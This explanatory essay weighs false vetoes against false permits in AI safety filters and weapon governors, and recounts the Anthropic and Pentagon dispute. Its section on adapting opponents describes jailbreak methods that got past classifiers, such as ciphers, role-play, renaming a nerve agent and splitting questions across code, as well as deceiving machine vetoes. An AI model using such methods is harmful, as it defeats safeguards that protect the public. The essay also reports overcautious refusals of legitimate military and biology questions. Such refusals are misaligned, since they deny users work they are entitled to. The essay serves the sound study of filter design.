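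The format also contributes, because a model that chooses one of three letters can't deflect. Johns and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if it doesn't give a letter. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, but these figures can't serve as a false-permit rate because they count both overly permissive and overly strict answers as errors.

Neither test measures how often a soldier would be refused in a normal week of work. The 98.2% is a rate for questions chosen because models refuse them, and the 1.7% is for questions cleaned of much that would make models refuse. To measure the everyday rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of the questions units actually send and have people who know the law and the mission label them.

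Other researchers have looked for military false permits. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help in violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90%. These requests were overt, and a planner who describes a target badly or dishonestly would not ask so plainly. In *WARBENCH* (2026), which uses 136 military scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3% and scored 85.0% for legal compliance on the ones it answered. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across all models, at 38% of the total. Commanders may prefer a model that rarely refuses, but some of the additional answers will recommend unlawful attacks.

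### The same filter in seven percentages

Companies can describe the same filter with very different numbers, all of them correct. An invented chatbot has 1,000 users, and in a month each has ten sessions of 20 requests, for a total of 200,000 requests. Thirty of these are harmful, and the filter catches 25. It also blocks 100 of the 2,000 harmless biology questions. These 100 false vetoes occur in 80 sessions and affect 50 users.

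| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False vetoes per request | 100 ÷ 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Sessions with a false veto | 80 ÷ 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Users with a false veto | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| False vetoes per harmless biology question | 100 ÷ 2,000 | 5% |
| Share of blocks that were mistaken | 100 ÷ 125 | 80% |
| False permits per request | 5 ÷ 200,000 | 0.0025% |
| False permits per harmful request | 5 ÷ 30 | 17% |

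A company defending this filter will quote the per-request figure of 0.05%, which is so low mainly because most people never ask about biology. An angry biologist will quote the 80%. The 100 blocks reached only 50 users because the same people kept asking the same kind of question. Had the blocks fallen on requests at random, they would have reached about 95 users. Someone who does this work every day is blocked on about 5% of their questions, or one in 20.

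The per-request figure can also fall when the filter makes just as many mistakes. If users send enough short messages about other things to double the total number of requests, the figure halves, even though the same 50 people still get the same 100 blocks. The rate of false permits per request is even less useful, because a filter that caught none of the 30 harmful requests would still have a rate of only 0.015%.

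A trigger rate, such as the one Anthropic gave for Fable 5's sessions, counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so nobody can calculate a false-veto rate from it without reviewing the blocks. Anyone comparing two filters should ask for the raw counts, including how many legitimate users work in the field each filter covers.

### What no misses in 300 trials means

Suppose testers send a filter 300 harmful requests and it blocks every one. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the filter misses a fraction p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

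(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A filter that lets through 1% of harmful requests would still block all 300 in a test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, 300 trials without a miss therefore rule out miss rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. In general, n trials without a miss give an upper limit of about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

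The trials also have to differ from each other, because repeating a prompt measures how consistent a model is and gives little evidence of how it would treat a prompt it hasn't seen. Weidener and colleagues tested their 19 models on a separate set of clearly harmful prompts, and seven models refused 75 times out of 75. The published 95% interval for these models has a lower bound of 95.1%. But the 75 trials consisted of 15 prompts, each sent five times. If a model nearly always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the evidence is closer to 15 trials than to 75, and with 15 trials the same formula gives a lower bound of about 80%.

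Small samples cause the most trouble in reviews of real traffic. Suppose a filter allowed a million exchanges, of which 10,000 scored just under the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those 10,000 and find 20 harmful ones, so they estimate 200 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of that larger group, or almost 3,000 exchanges, could still be harmful. Most of the false permits could therefore be in the group where the reviewers found none.

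A miss rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the harmful requests in the test resemble the ones the filter will receive. Attackers don't send random requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once one wording works, other people can copy it, and the miss rate for that wording is then close to 100%. The number of hours skilled testers needed to break the filter is probably a better guide than any percentage to how well it will resist a determined attacker.

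### Testing a weapon's veto

On a test range, the testers know what each target is because they put it there. They can disconnect the weapon, set out tanks, decoys, ambulances and volunteers dressed as farmers, and record every time the governor would have fired or held fire. This gives both error rates for those conditions. The testers can repeat the trial at night, in dust or with a damaged camera, and check whether the veto acts in time. They can also test the certainty figure λ by taking all the cases where the software reported about 0.95 and counting how many of the targets were combatants.

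It is very hard to run enough realistic trials, because each one needs vehicles, people and a day in the desert. Three hundred flawless trials would not rule out a 1% error rate, or a much higher one if the same 15 volunteers appeared in all of them. Simulation can easily supply millions of runs, but a programmer has to guess how a frightened family behaves at a checkpoint, and the results can be no better than that guess. Arkin's simulations, for instance, assumed correct identification. Written tests can't replace realistic trials either. Johns and colleagues point out that theirs doesn't cover sensor uncertainty or deliberate deception.

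A test range also can't reproduce the mix of people in a war. Testers might use equal numbers of fighters and civilians to save time. Even if 98% of the people the software labels as fighters in that test are fighters, most of the people it labels as fighters could be civilians in a village where fighters are rare. Testers can't know what an enemy will do after learning which features make the governor hold fire, either.

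In combat the mix of cases is real, but often nobody knows which decisions were correct. The number of confirmed civilian deaths is a minimum, because investigators can't reach every site. After a veto, the target usually leaves, and the force may never learn whether he was a fighter. Later intelligence will identify some of these people, most likely the important ones, so the known false vetoes will not be typical of the rest.

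An army could learn more by running a governor silently beside human crews, with no power to stop them, and recording when it would have blocked a shot. Investigators could then examine the strikes where the crew and the governor disagreed. This would catch some errors of both kinds before anyone relied on the system. It would miss cases where both made the same mistake, for example because they used the same blurred image. Those cases may be the most common kind of false permit.

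## Choosing the threshold

Suppose a detector reports a 3% chance that a request is harmful. Whether to block it depends on how bad it would be to block a harmless request and how bad it would be to allow a harmful one. Once someone has estimated both, a short calculation gives the threshold.

Call the probability of harm p. Blocking is a mistake only if the case was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_veto, where C_veto is the cost of a false veto. Allowing is a mistake only if the case was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_permit, where C_permit is the cost of a false permit. The veto should block when allowing has the higher expected cost:

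p × C_permit > (1 − p) × C_veto

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_veto / (C_veto + C_permit)

If R is the cost ratio, C_permit ÷ C_veto, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + R). Doubling both costs therefore changes nothing.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and notes that it can be right to block a case that is probably fine. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed, and refusing a thief is worth $20 to the bank. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A chatbot company likewise has no reason to use the same threshold for questions about viruses and questions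 about tax.

Elkan also warned against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. Someone who counts the same attack as a gain when it is blocked and as a loss when it is allowed accidentally doubles R.

### The governor's τ

If planners judge that wrongly firing is 20 times worse than wrongly holding fire, the threshold is 1/21. The robot should then hold fire whenever there is more than a 4.8% chance that the target is protected, meaning that the law forbids attacking it. The governor's λ is the opposite probability, that the target is a combatant, so λ must be at least 20/21, or about 0.952, for the robot to fire. This minimum, τ, rises to 0.990 for a ratio of 100 and 0.999 for a ratio of 1,000.

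The calculation also works backward: a planner who sets τ at 0.9 is treating a wrongful shot as nine times as bad as a missed one, and a commander can ask whether the planner believes that. The 4.8% applies only to the most doubtful shot the robot would take. Most targets will score higher, so if λ is accurate, fewer than 4.8% of the people it fires at will be protected persons.

λ may well be inaccurate. Elkan discusses a common type of classifier that usually ranks cases in the right order but reports probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to set the cutoff from a record of how cases with each score turned out. If only 80% of the targets that scored 0.95 were combatants, a robot with τ = 0.95 is accepting a 20% chance of shooting someone protected. That would be right only if a wrongful shot were four times as bad as a missed one.

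A λ that was accurate on the test range can be badly wrong elsewhere, because its accuracy depends on the base rate of fighters. Suppose half the people on the range were fighters, and a reading of 0.95 there was correct 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. In a village where one adult in 20 is a fighter, the odds before any reading are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same reading now gives odds of 19 × 1/19, or 1 to 1, so the robot would be firing at people who are only 50% likely to be fighters. To be 95.2% sure in the village, it would need a reading of about 0.997 on the scale from the range.

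Elkan proved the general formula for this correction. It assumes that only the mix of fighters and farmers has changed, and that each group looks the same to the sensors in both places. A τ fixed in advance works if the perception software gets an estimate of the local mix and adjusts λ. Otherwise, the same τ will permit very different risks on an empty road and in a market.

### Two settings for a chatbot

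Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has two possible settings. Setting A catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, while setting B catches 80% and blocks 0.1%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
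| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.9% | 7.4% |

A misses 15 fewer harmful requests than B but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. B is therefore better only if missing a harmful request is less than about 600 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (9,000 ÷ 15 = 600).

Setting A can be justified if the ratio is high enough, even though more than 99% of its blocks are mistakes. Assume that A blocks everything B does, plus about 9,014 more requests. Fifteen of those, or 0.17%, are harmful, which matches the threshold 1 / (1 + R) for a ratio of 600. Someone who thinks a false permit is 5,000 times as bad as a false block should therefore want those requests blocked, even though nearly all of them are innocent.

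Running no filter would miss 80 more harmful requests than B but let through 1,000 more harmless ones, so it is better than B if the ratio is below 12.5. Blocking everything beats A only if the ratio is above about 198,000. The invented biology estimates used earlier for pricing gave a ratio of either 1,000 or 1, depending on the chance of an attack. Setting A is the better choice at 1,000, and no filter is better at 1, so the disagreement about that chance matters far more here than fine-tuning the threshold.

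A change in the base rate moves the break-even point. If 1,000 of the million requests are harmful instead of 100, A catches 150 more of them than B, with almost the same number of extra false vetoes as before. A is then better at ratios above 60, and 8.7% of its blocks are correct. If only 10 are harmful, A is better only at ratios above 6,000, and about one in 1,000 of its blocks is correct. The base rate isn't in the threshold formula, but it changes the probability of harm at each score, so a score that justified a block during a wave of attacks may not justify one in a quiet month.

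### Moving along the curve and improving it

Switching from A to B exchanges one kind of error for the other. A detector's *trade-off curve* is the set of all pairs of error rates it can reach at different thresholds, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve. A better detector has a better curve, so both error rates can fall at once. A company that announces fewer false vetoes may have either moved the threshold or improved the detector, and users can't tell from the announcement whether more harmful requests now get through.

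Anthropic's classifiers went through both kinds of change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an initial prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks, none of the 183 active testers found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. But few people would use a chatbot that refuses almost half their requests.

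The team then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics in the classifiers' constitution, recalibrated the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The revised version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the testers' old attacks than the prototype had. Loosening the threshold alone could not have reduced both over-blocking and under-blocking, so the trade-off curve must have improved. The size of the improvement is less certain, because those attacks were developed against the prototype and nobody had yet tried to break the revised version.

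The version with the best-known results covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Part of the drop from 1.74% to 0.38% may reflect the shorter list of forbidden topics rather than a looser threshold or a better detector.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false vetoes, rather than estimating a cost ratio. The limits included an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and 5 points on OR-Bench. A company can agree on a tolerable rate of refusals much more easily than on what cost to assign to a chemical attack. But a fixed limit still implies some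 cost ratio, and it allows the same number of false vetoes whether attacks are rare or common.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in 2026. Their testers counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100% | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
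|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system: a probe first, then a probe and a classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Letting one classifier see both the request and the answer roughly halved both over-blocking and under-blocking, so this change also improved the trade-off between them, though it took 50% more compute to run. Splitting the work into stages then cut the compute to a low level. The last step is harder to interpret, because vulnerabilities fell while refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, and a stricter threshold on an unchanged detector could produce the same pattern.

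Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this problem in a separate experiment. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then counted how many of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges each one missed. Combining a probe with a small classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of ordinary classifiers. This seems to be because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers tend to make the same ones. This comparison is worth asking for when a company says its filter has improved, but it can hide a change in who gets refused. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, although its overall refusal rate was the same.

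Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute and reduces refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on a later model. The paper's table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about a third.

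The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is also weaker than it seems. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The final system certainly costs much less to run and is probably harder to break.

### Answers between yes and no

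So far the veto has had two choices, but other responses can cost less than either.

One option is to check doubtful cases a second time, as both the governor and the two-stage classifier do. In the final Anthropic system, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which flagged roughly one in a hundred of those exchanges.

A second look can be worthwhile even when the score would permit the action. Suppose a target has a 3% chance of being protected, and shooting a protected target is 20 times as bad as letting a combatant escape. If letting a combatant escape counts as 1 unit of harm, firing now has an expected harm of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. Suppose also that a second look would settle whether the target is protected, but the target might escape first. An escape matters only if the target is a combatant, so the expected harm of waiting is 0.97 times the chance of escape. Waiting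 is better unless that chance is above about 62%. Arkin's design calls for a better view only when a target scores below τ, so it would fire immediately here, even if the target were a truck stuck in the mud that could not escape.

A chatbot can also give part of an answer. Suppose that fully answering an attacker is 100 times as bad as refusing an honest user, which puts the ordinary threshold at about 1%. Now add a partial answer that does a twentieth of the harm in an attacker's hands and costs an honest user 0.3 of a refusal. Comparing the three expected costs gives two thresholds:

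- below a 0.3% chance of harm, answer in full
- between 0.3% and 12%, answer in part
- above 12%, refuse

Most users in the middle band gain, because they would otherwise have got a refusal, but those between 0.3% and 1% lose, because they would have got a full answer. The fireworks technician with the circuit question loses in this way with GPT-5.

OpenAI calls its version of this *safe completions*. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. OpenAI also changed the written policy, so that the model now judges whether its answer would make harm materially easier rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For instance, the model may now outline how car thieves usually work but may not give a procedure. If a user announces a plan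 to blow up a building, it should refuse to give even an outline.

The team tested this on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5's answers complied with the safety policy more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Because these two models differ in many other ways, a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training provides better evidence. In that pair, training on safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal acts. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained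 model's answer more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for the threshold because a false permit does less harm when the answer reveals less.

The gains in helpfulness should be discounted somewhat, because the automated grader gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4, the lowest score, and a refusal with safety advice 2. A model that explains its refusals therefore scores higher on malicious prompts, even if nobody wanted the explanation. The human comparisons are more convincing. Neither test covers an attacker who collects harmless-looking parts over many conversations and combines them.

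Researchers can also improve refusals without changing which requests the system refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering blocked responses toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This makes false vetoes less harmful but no less frequent.

Falling back to a weaker model also reduces the harm of blocking an honest user, which lowers the threshold for blocking. If a false permit is 100 times as bad as a refusal, and an answer from the weaker model is only a tenth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.1%. So a company with a good fallback should block more often. Whether its users end up better off depends on how many more requests it blocks, since twenty times as many vetoes, each a tenth as harmful, do twice as much harm in total.

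Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that during Fable 5's first week, the question "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model. Fable was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. Someone with a homework question lost almost nothing from the rerouting, but people who needed to know what Fable itself could do lost much more. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts and rerouted others. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

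The harm from over-blocking also depends on whether the user knows about it. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's answers about developing advanced language models without telling anyone. Researchers objected that they would no longer know when to trust the model, and within days the company switched to a visible fallback for these requests as well. Without a notice, a user may rely on a bad answer instead of going elsewhere.

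### Opponents who adapt

The threshold formula assumes that p is a fixed property of the case, but an opponent who learns how the veto works can change p by making a harmful case look harmless.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a simpler veto than Arkin's, called minimally-just AI. A human chooses the target, and the weapon aborts the strike if it unexpectedly detects something protected there, such as a red cross or a sign of surrender. It does not judge proportionality or decide when an attack is justified. They thought that leaving out this more complex reasoning would avoid many chances for fatal error. The obvious way for an enemy to exploit such a veto is to display a protected symbol falsely.

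An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. This would be *perfidy*, the war crime of inviting an opponent's trust in a legal protection to betray it, but Galliott and Scholz accept that many fighters ignore the law. They suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, watching for repeated use of the trick, and logging every abort. Their main safeguard is that the weapon aborts only when it detects a symbol "unexpectedly", so it ignores one that planners already know about and have concluded is false.

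This works for a building that planners have watched for a week, but it doesn't help with a truck painted this morning. It also removes the veto's protection when planners have made the worst possible mistake and decided that a real hospital is fake.

The cost ratio shows why disguising military vehicles as ambulances is so attractive. With a ratio of 20, the robot holds fire when the chance that the target is protected is above 4.8%. Even if nine out of ten vehicles with a red cross were fakes, each would have a 10% chance of being a real ambulance, so the robot would hold fire on all of them. A stricter veto makes the disguise more reliable. If the fakes then start killing soldiers, each false veto does more harm, so the ratio falls, the threshold rises, and the robot takes more risks with real ambulances. This danger to the sick and wounded is a large part of why the law forbids the disguise.

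Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe this as a compliance paradox in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. The defenders' software classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and minutes later the convoy releases attack drones. No human has believed anything false, so it is unclear whether the treaty's language about "confidence" applies. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that it should, because what matters is that the signal caused the restraint. They add that a trick that works on one machine can work on a whole fleet, and that attackers can easily learn how a system behaves by probing it if it applies a rule with perfect consistency.

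People may not be able to see the deceptive signal. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which markings that looked like ordinary wear made a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs every time. A second team found that detectors, which have to locate a sign in a scene before labeling it, still recognized the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz, writing in 2018, conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works at every angle and in every light, but the evidence came from traffic signs, whose designers had no enemy to plan for. They also want to publish the recognition software so that everyone can test and strengthen it, which would let an enemy practice against it too.

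A better emblem could help more than a better threshold. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a machine-readable signal that works across several frequencies and uses encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. If nothing but a real ambulance could send the signal, a veto could block every attack on a vehicle sending it, and opponents would gain little. However, someone would have to distribute the keys in a war zone and keep them from being stolen, including when an ambulance is stolen.

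People who attack chatbots lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a version of its classifiers and left the filter unchanged for the whole week. The filter held for five days. On the last two, four participants got past it on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with an innocent word. An automatic grader made the test easier than a real attack by telling participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the recipe. Anthropic could also have watched for people who kept triggering the filter and updated the filter while they worked.

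Later attackers split a forbidden question into fragments, scattered them through a computer program, and had the model reassemble it. In response, Cunningham and colleagues built the classifier that reads the request and answer together. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version that followed, but expert testers outside the bounty program found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

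Disguises of this kind make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%. A false permit obtained this way is therefore probably less harmful than one obtained by asking plainly, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce capability less.

All this limits what a stricter threshold can achieve. Moving from setting B to setting A stops 15 more harmful requests only while attackers keep writing as they did when the rates were measured. Careless attackers may do so, but skilled ones will look for wording that scores near zero, which gets past both settings. Meanwhile, honest users still face A's 9,000 extra false vetoes per million requests. Against skilled attackers, noticing the attempts and continuing to change the detector does more good than a stricter threshold.

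For Fable 5, Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. Outside testers had found none at launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Honest users need its fallback notice, but attackers can also use the notice to see which attempts failed.

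## Deciding who may set and change the threshold

The threshold formula depends on a cost ratio, and whoever chooses the ratio decides how much risk other people will bear. Armies faced this problem with ordinary bombs long before anyone designed an ethical governor. The US military has mainly handled it by requiring approval from someone more senior as the expected harm to civilians rises.

### Approval by rank

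The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method, called *collateral damage estimation*, in an instruction whose 2009 and 2012 versions are public. Analysts work through up to five levels. They first confirm what the target is and check whether anything civilian lies within reach of the blast. If something does, they look for a weapon, a fuze and a direction of attack that would spare it. They go on to the fifth level only if no such option exists. There they use the type of building and the time of day to estimate how many civilians would die.

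The rules of engagement for each operation specify who may approve a strike at each level. For years they also set a cutoff for expected civilian deaths, above which a commander had to ask someone more senior. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In July of that year, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and had received approval for all of them.

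A cutoff like this makes someone further from the mission review the case and take responsibility for it, but doesn't forbid any action. The rule may have had an effect despite the perfect approval record, because commanders may have dropped weaker proposals that they didn't want to defend in Washington.

The system also depends on an estimate of civilian casualties that lower-ranking staff produce. The estimate assumes that analysts have identified the target correctly, and it leaves out people who happen to drive into the area. If analysts mistake a family for bombers, they count no civilians, and the strike may never go to a senior officer for approval.

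The cutoffs and the rank needed to approve a strike have both changed from war to war. In 2022, after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan that put civilian-harm specialists in its commands. In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it moved to close their offices and let commanders approve some strikes outside war zones that had previously needed a decision in Washington. Rules of engagement are usually classified while in force, so outsiders can't tell exactly who approves what today.

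### Five candidates

An AI veto adds a new candidate, because a company builds the component and may keep control of it after the sale.

| Who | What they know | What they gain from loosening | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | How the model fails in tests, and what each setting does to both error rates | Sales and fewer complaints | Owners, customers, regulators |
| **Deploying organization** | Its own users and traffic, and what a block costs them | Faster work | For an army, civilian leaders; for a hospital, patients and licensing bodies |
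| **Commander** | The mission, the ground and the troops at risk | Completed missions and fewer losses | Higher ranks and military law |
| **Lawmaker** | General evidence, but few individual cases | Credit for a strong military or industry | Voters |
| **Court** | Whatever the parties file, usually afterward | Very little | Higher courts and the constitution |

The people who know most about a particular case also gain most from a looser veto. A commander may be the only one who knows that the trucks on the road carry ammunition, but the commander's own soldiers will face that ammunition. Judges have almost nothing to gain, but they see a case months later and only if somebody sues.

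Lawmakers are too slow to set τ for every class of target or to reset it after a sensor upgrade, but they can set simple minimums. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, for a "five-second rule" that would give the human operator of an AI weapon time to evaluate its choice rather than just approve it.

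None of the five is accountable to the people who live where the bombs land. They answer to American voters, shareholders and generals, who live elsewhere. This is a good reason to include someone whose job is to count civilian deaths, as the specialists in the 2022 plan were supposed to do.

### The Pentagon's demand

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, its platform for about three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

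On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general policy. In its new AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that "we must accept" that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably behave as intended. He didn't say by how much, and his judgment covers everything the department does with AI. One project in the memo runs from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", while people were using GenAI.mil to build spreadsheets and write job descriptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on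 military AI use*. Moving fast is surely right for job descriptions, but that doesn't settle how much certainty to require before a weapon fires.

The memo also changed what program managers gain from loosening. Future funding was to depend mainly on each system's usage and its effect on missions, and the flagship projects had to report how quickly they deployed. The memo set no comparable measure of how often a system wrongly permits or blocks something. A manager whose budget depends on usage has a reason to remove anything that makes users give up, including correct vetoes.

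Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that at a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold any veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats imply opposite views of Claude, first as a danger to national security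 and then as essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He made the designation formal on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

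### What Anthropic could actually block

The "veto power" Hegseth described was a contract term. The customer had promised to observe Anthropic's two limits, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

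People on both sides often ran three different controls together.

| Control | What happens to a request that breaks it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract limit** | The model may well answer. If the supplier finds out, it can object, sue or end the contract | Supplier and customer, by agreement |
| **Trained refusal** | The model declines | The developer, by training a new version, which the customer can choose not to install |
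| **Classifier threshold** | The filter blocks whatever scores above it | Whoever runs the filter |

Changing one of these need not change the others. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" contract, Claude would still have refused whatever it had learned to refuse. If the Pentagon had kept both limits in the contract but received a model that never refused, the model would have answered an officer's requests even when they broke the contract.

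Michael moved between objecting to the model's thresholds and objecting to the permitted-use clauses. In February he told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications", which sounds like a request about refusals and thresholds. That complaint was reasonable, because companies tune their commercial models for the public, and those models flag a soldier's ordinary questions as dangerous. But the dispute that ended the relationship was about the two permitted-use clauses, which tuning would not have removed.

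Michael also described Anthropic's terms as broader than they were by the end of the negotiations. In a CNBC interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes similar language from Anthropic's usage policies. The California court that later heard the case found that the military's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one by January 2026, and that Anthropic was insisting on only two restrictions by the end of the negotiations.

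Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, which also helps explain an episode that Michael cited against the company. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection. A developer that can't see the prompts can only learn what its model is doing by asking. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop she hoped the company was asking about this, so that it could help the military use an unpredictable technology safely.

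### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

One law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the law was aimed at covert attacks and did not apply to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Her evidence included Michael's "very close" email and the government's continuing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, neither of which made sense if officials really feared sabotage.

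The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

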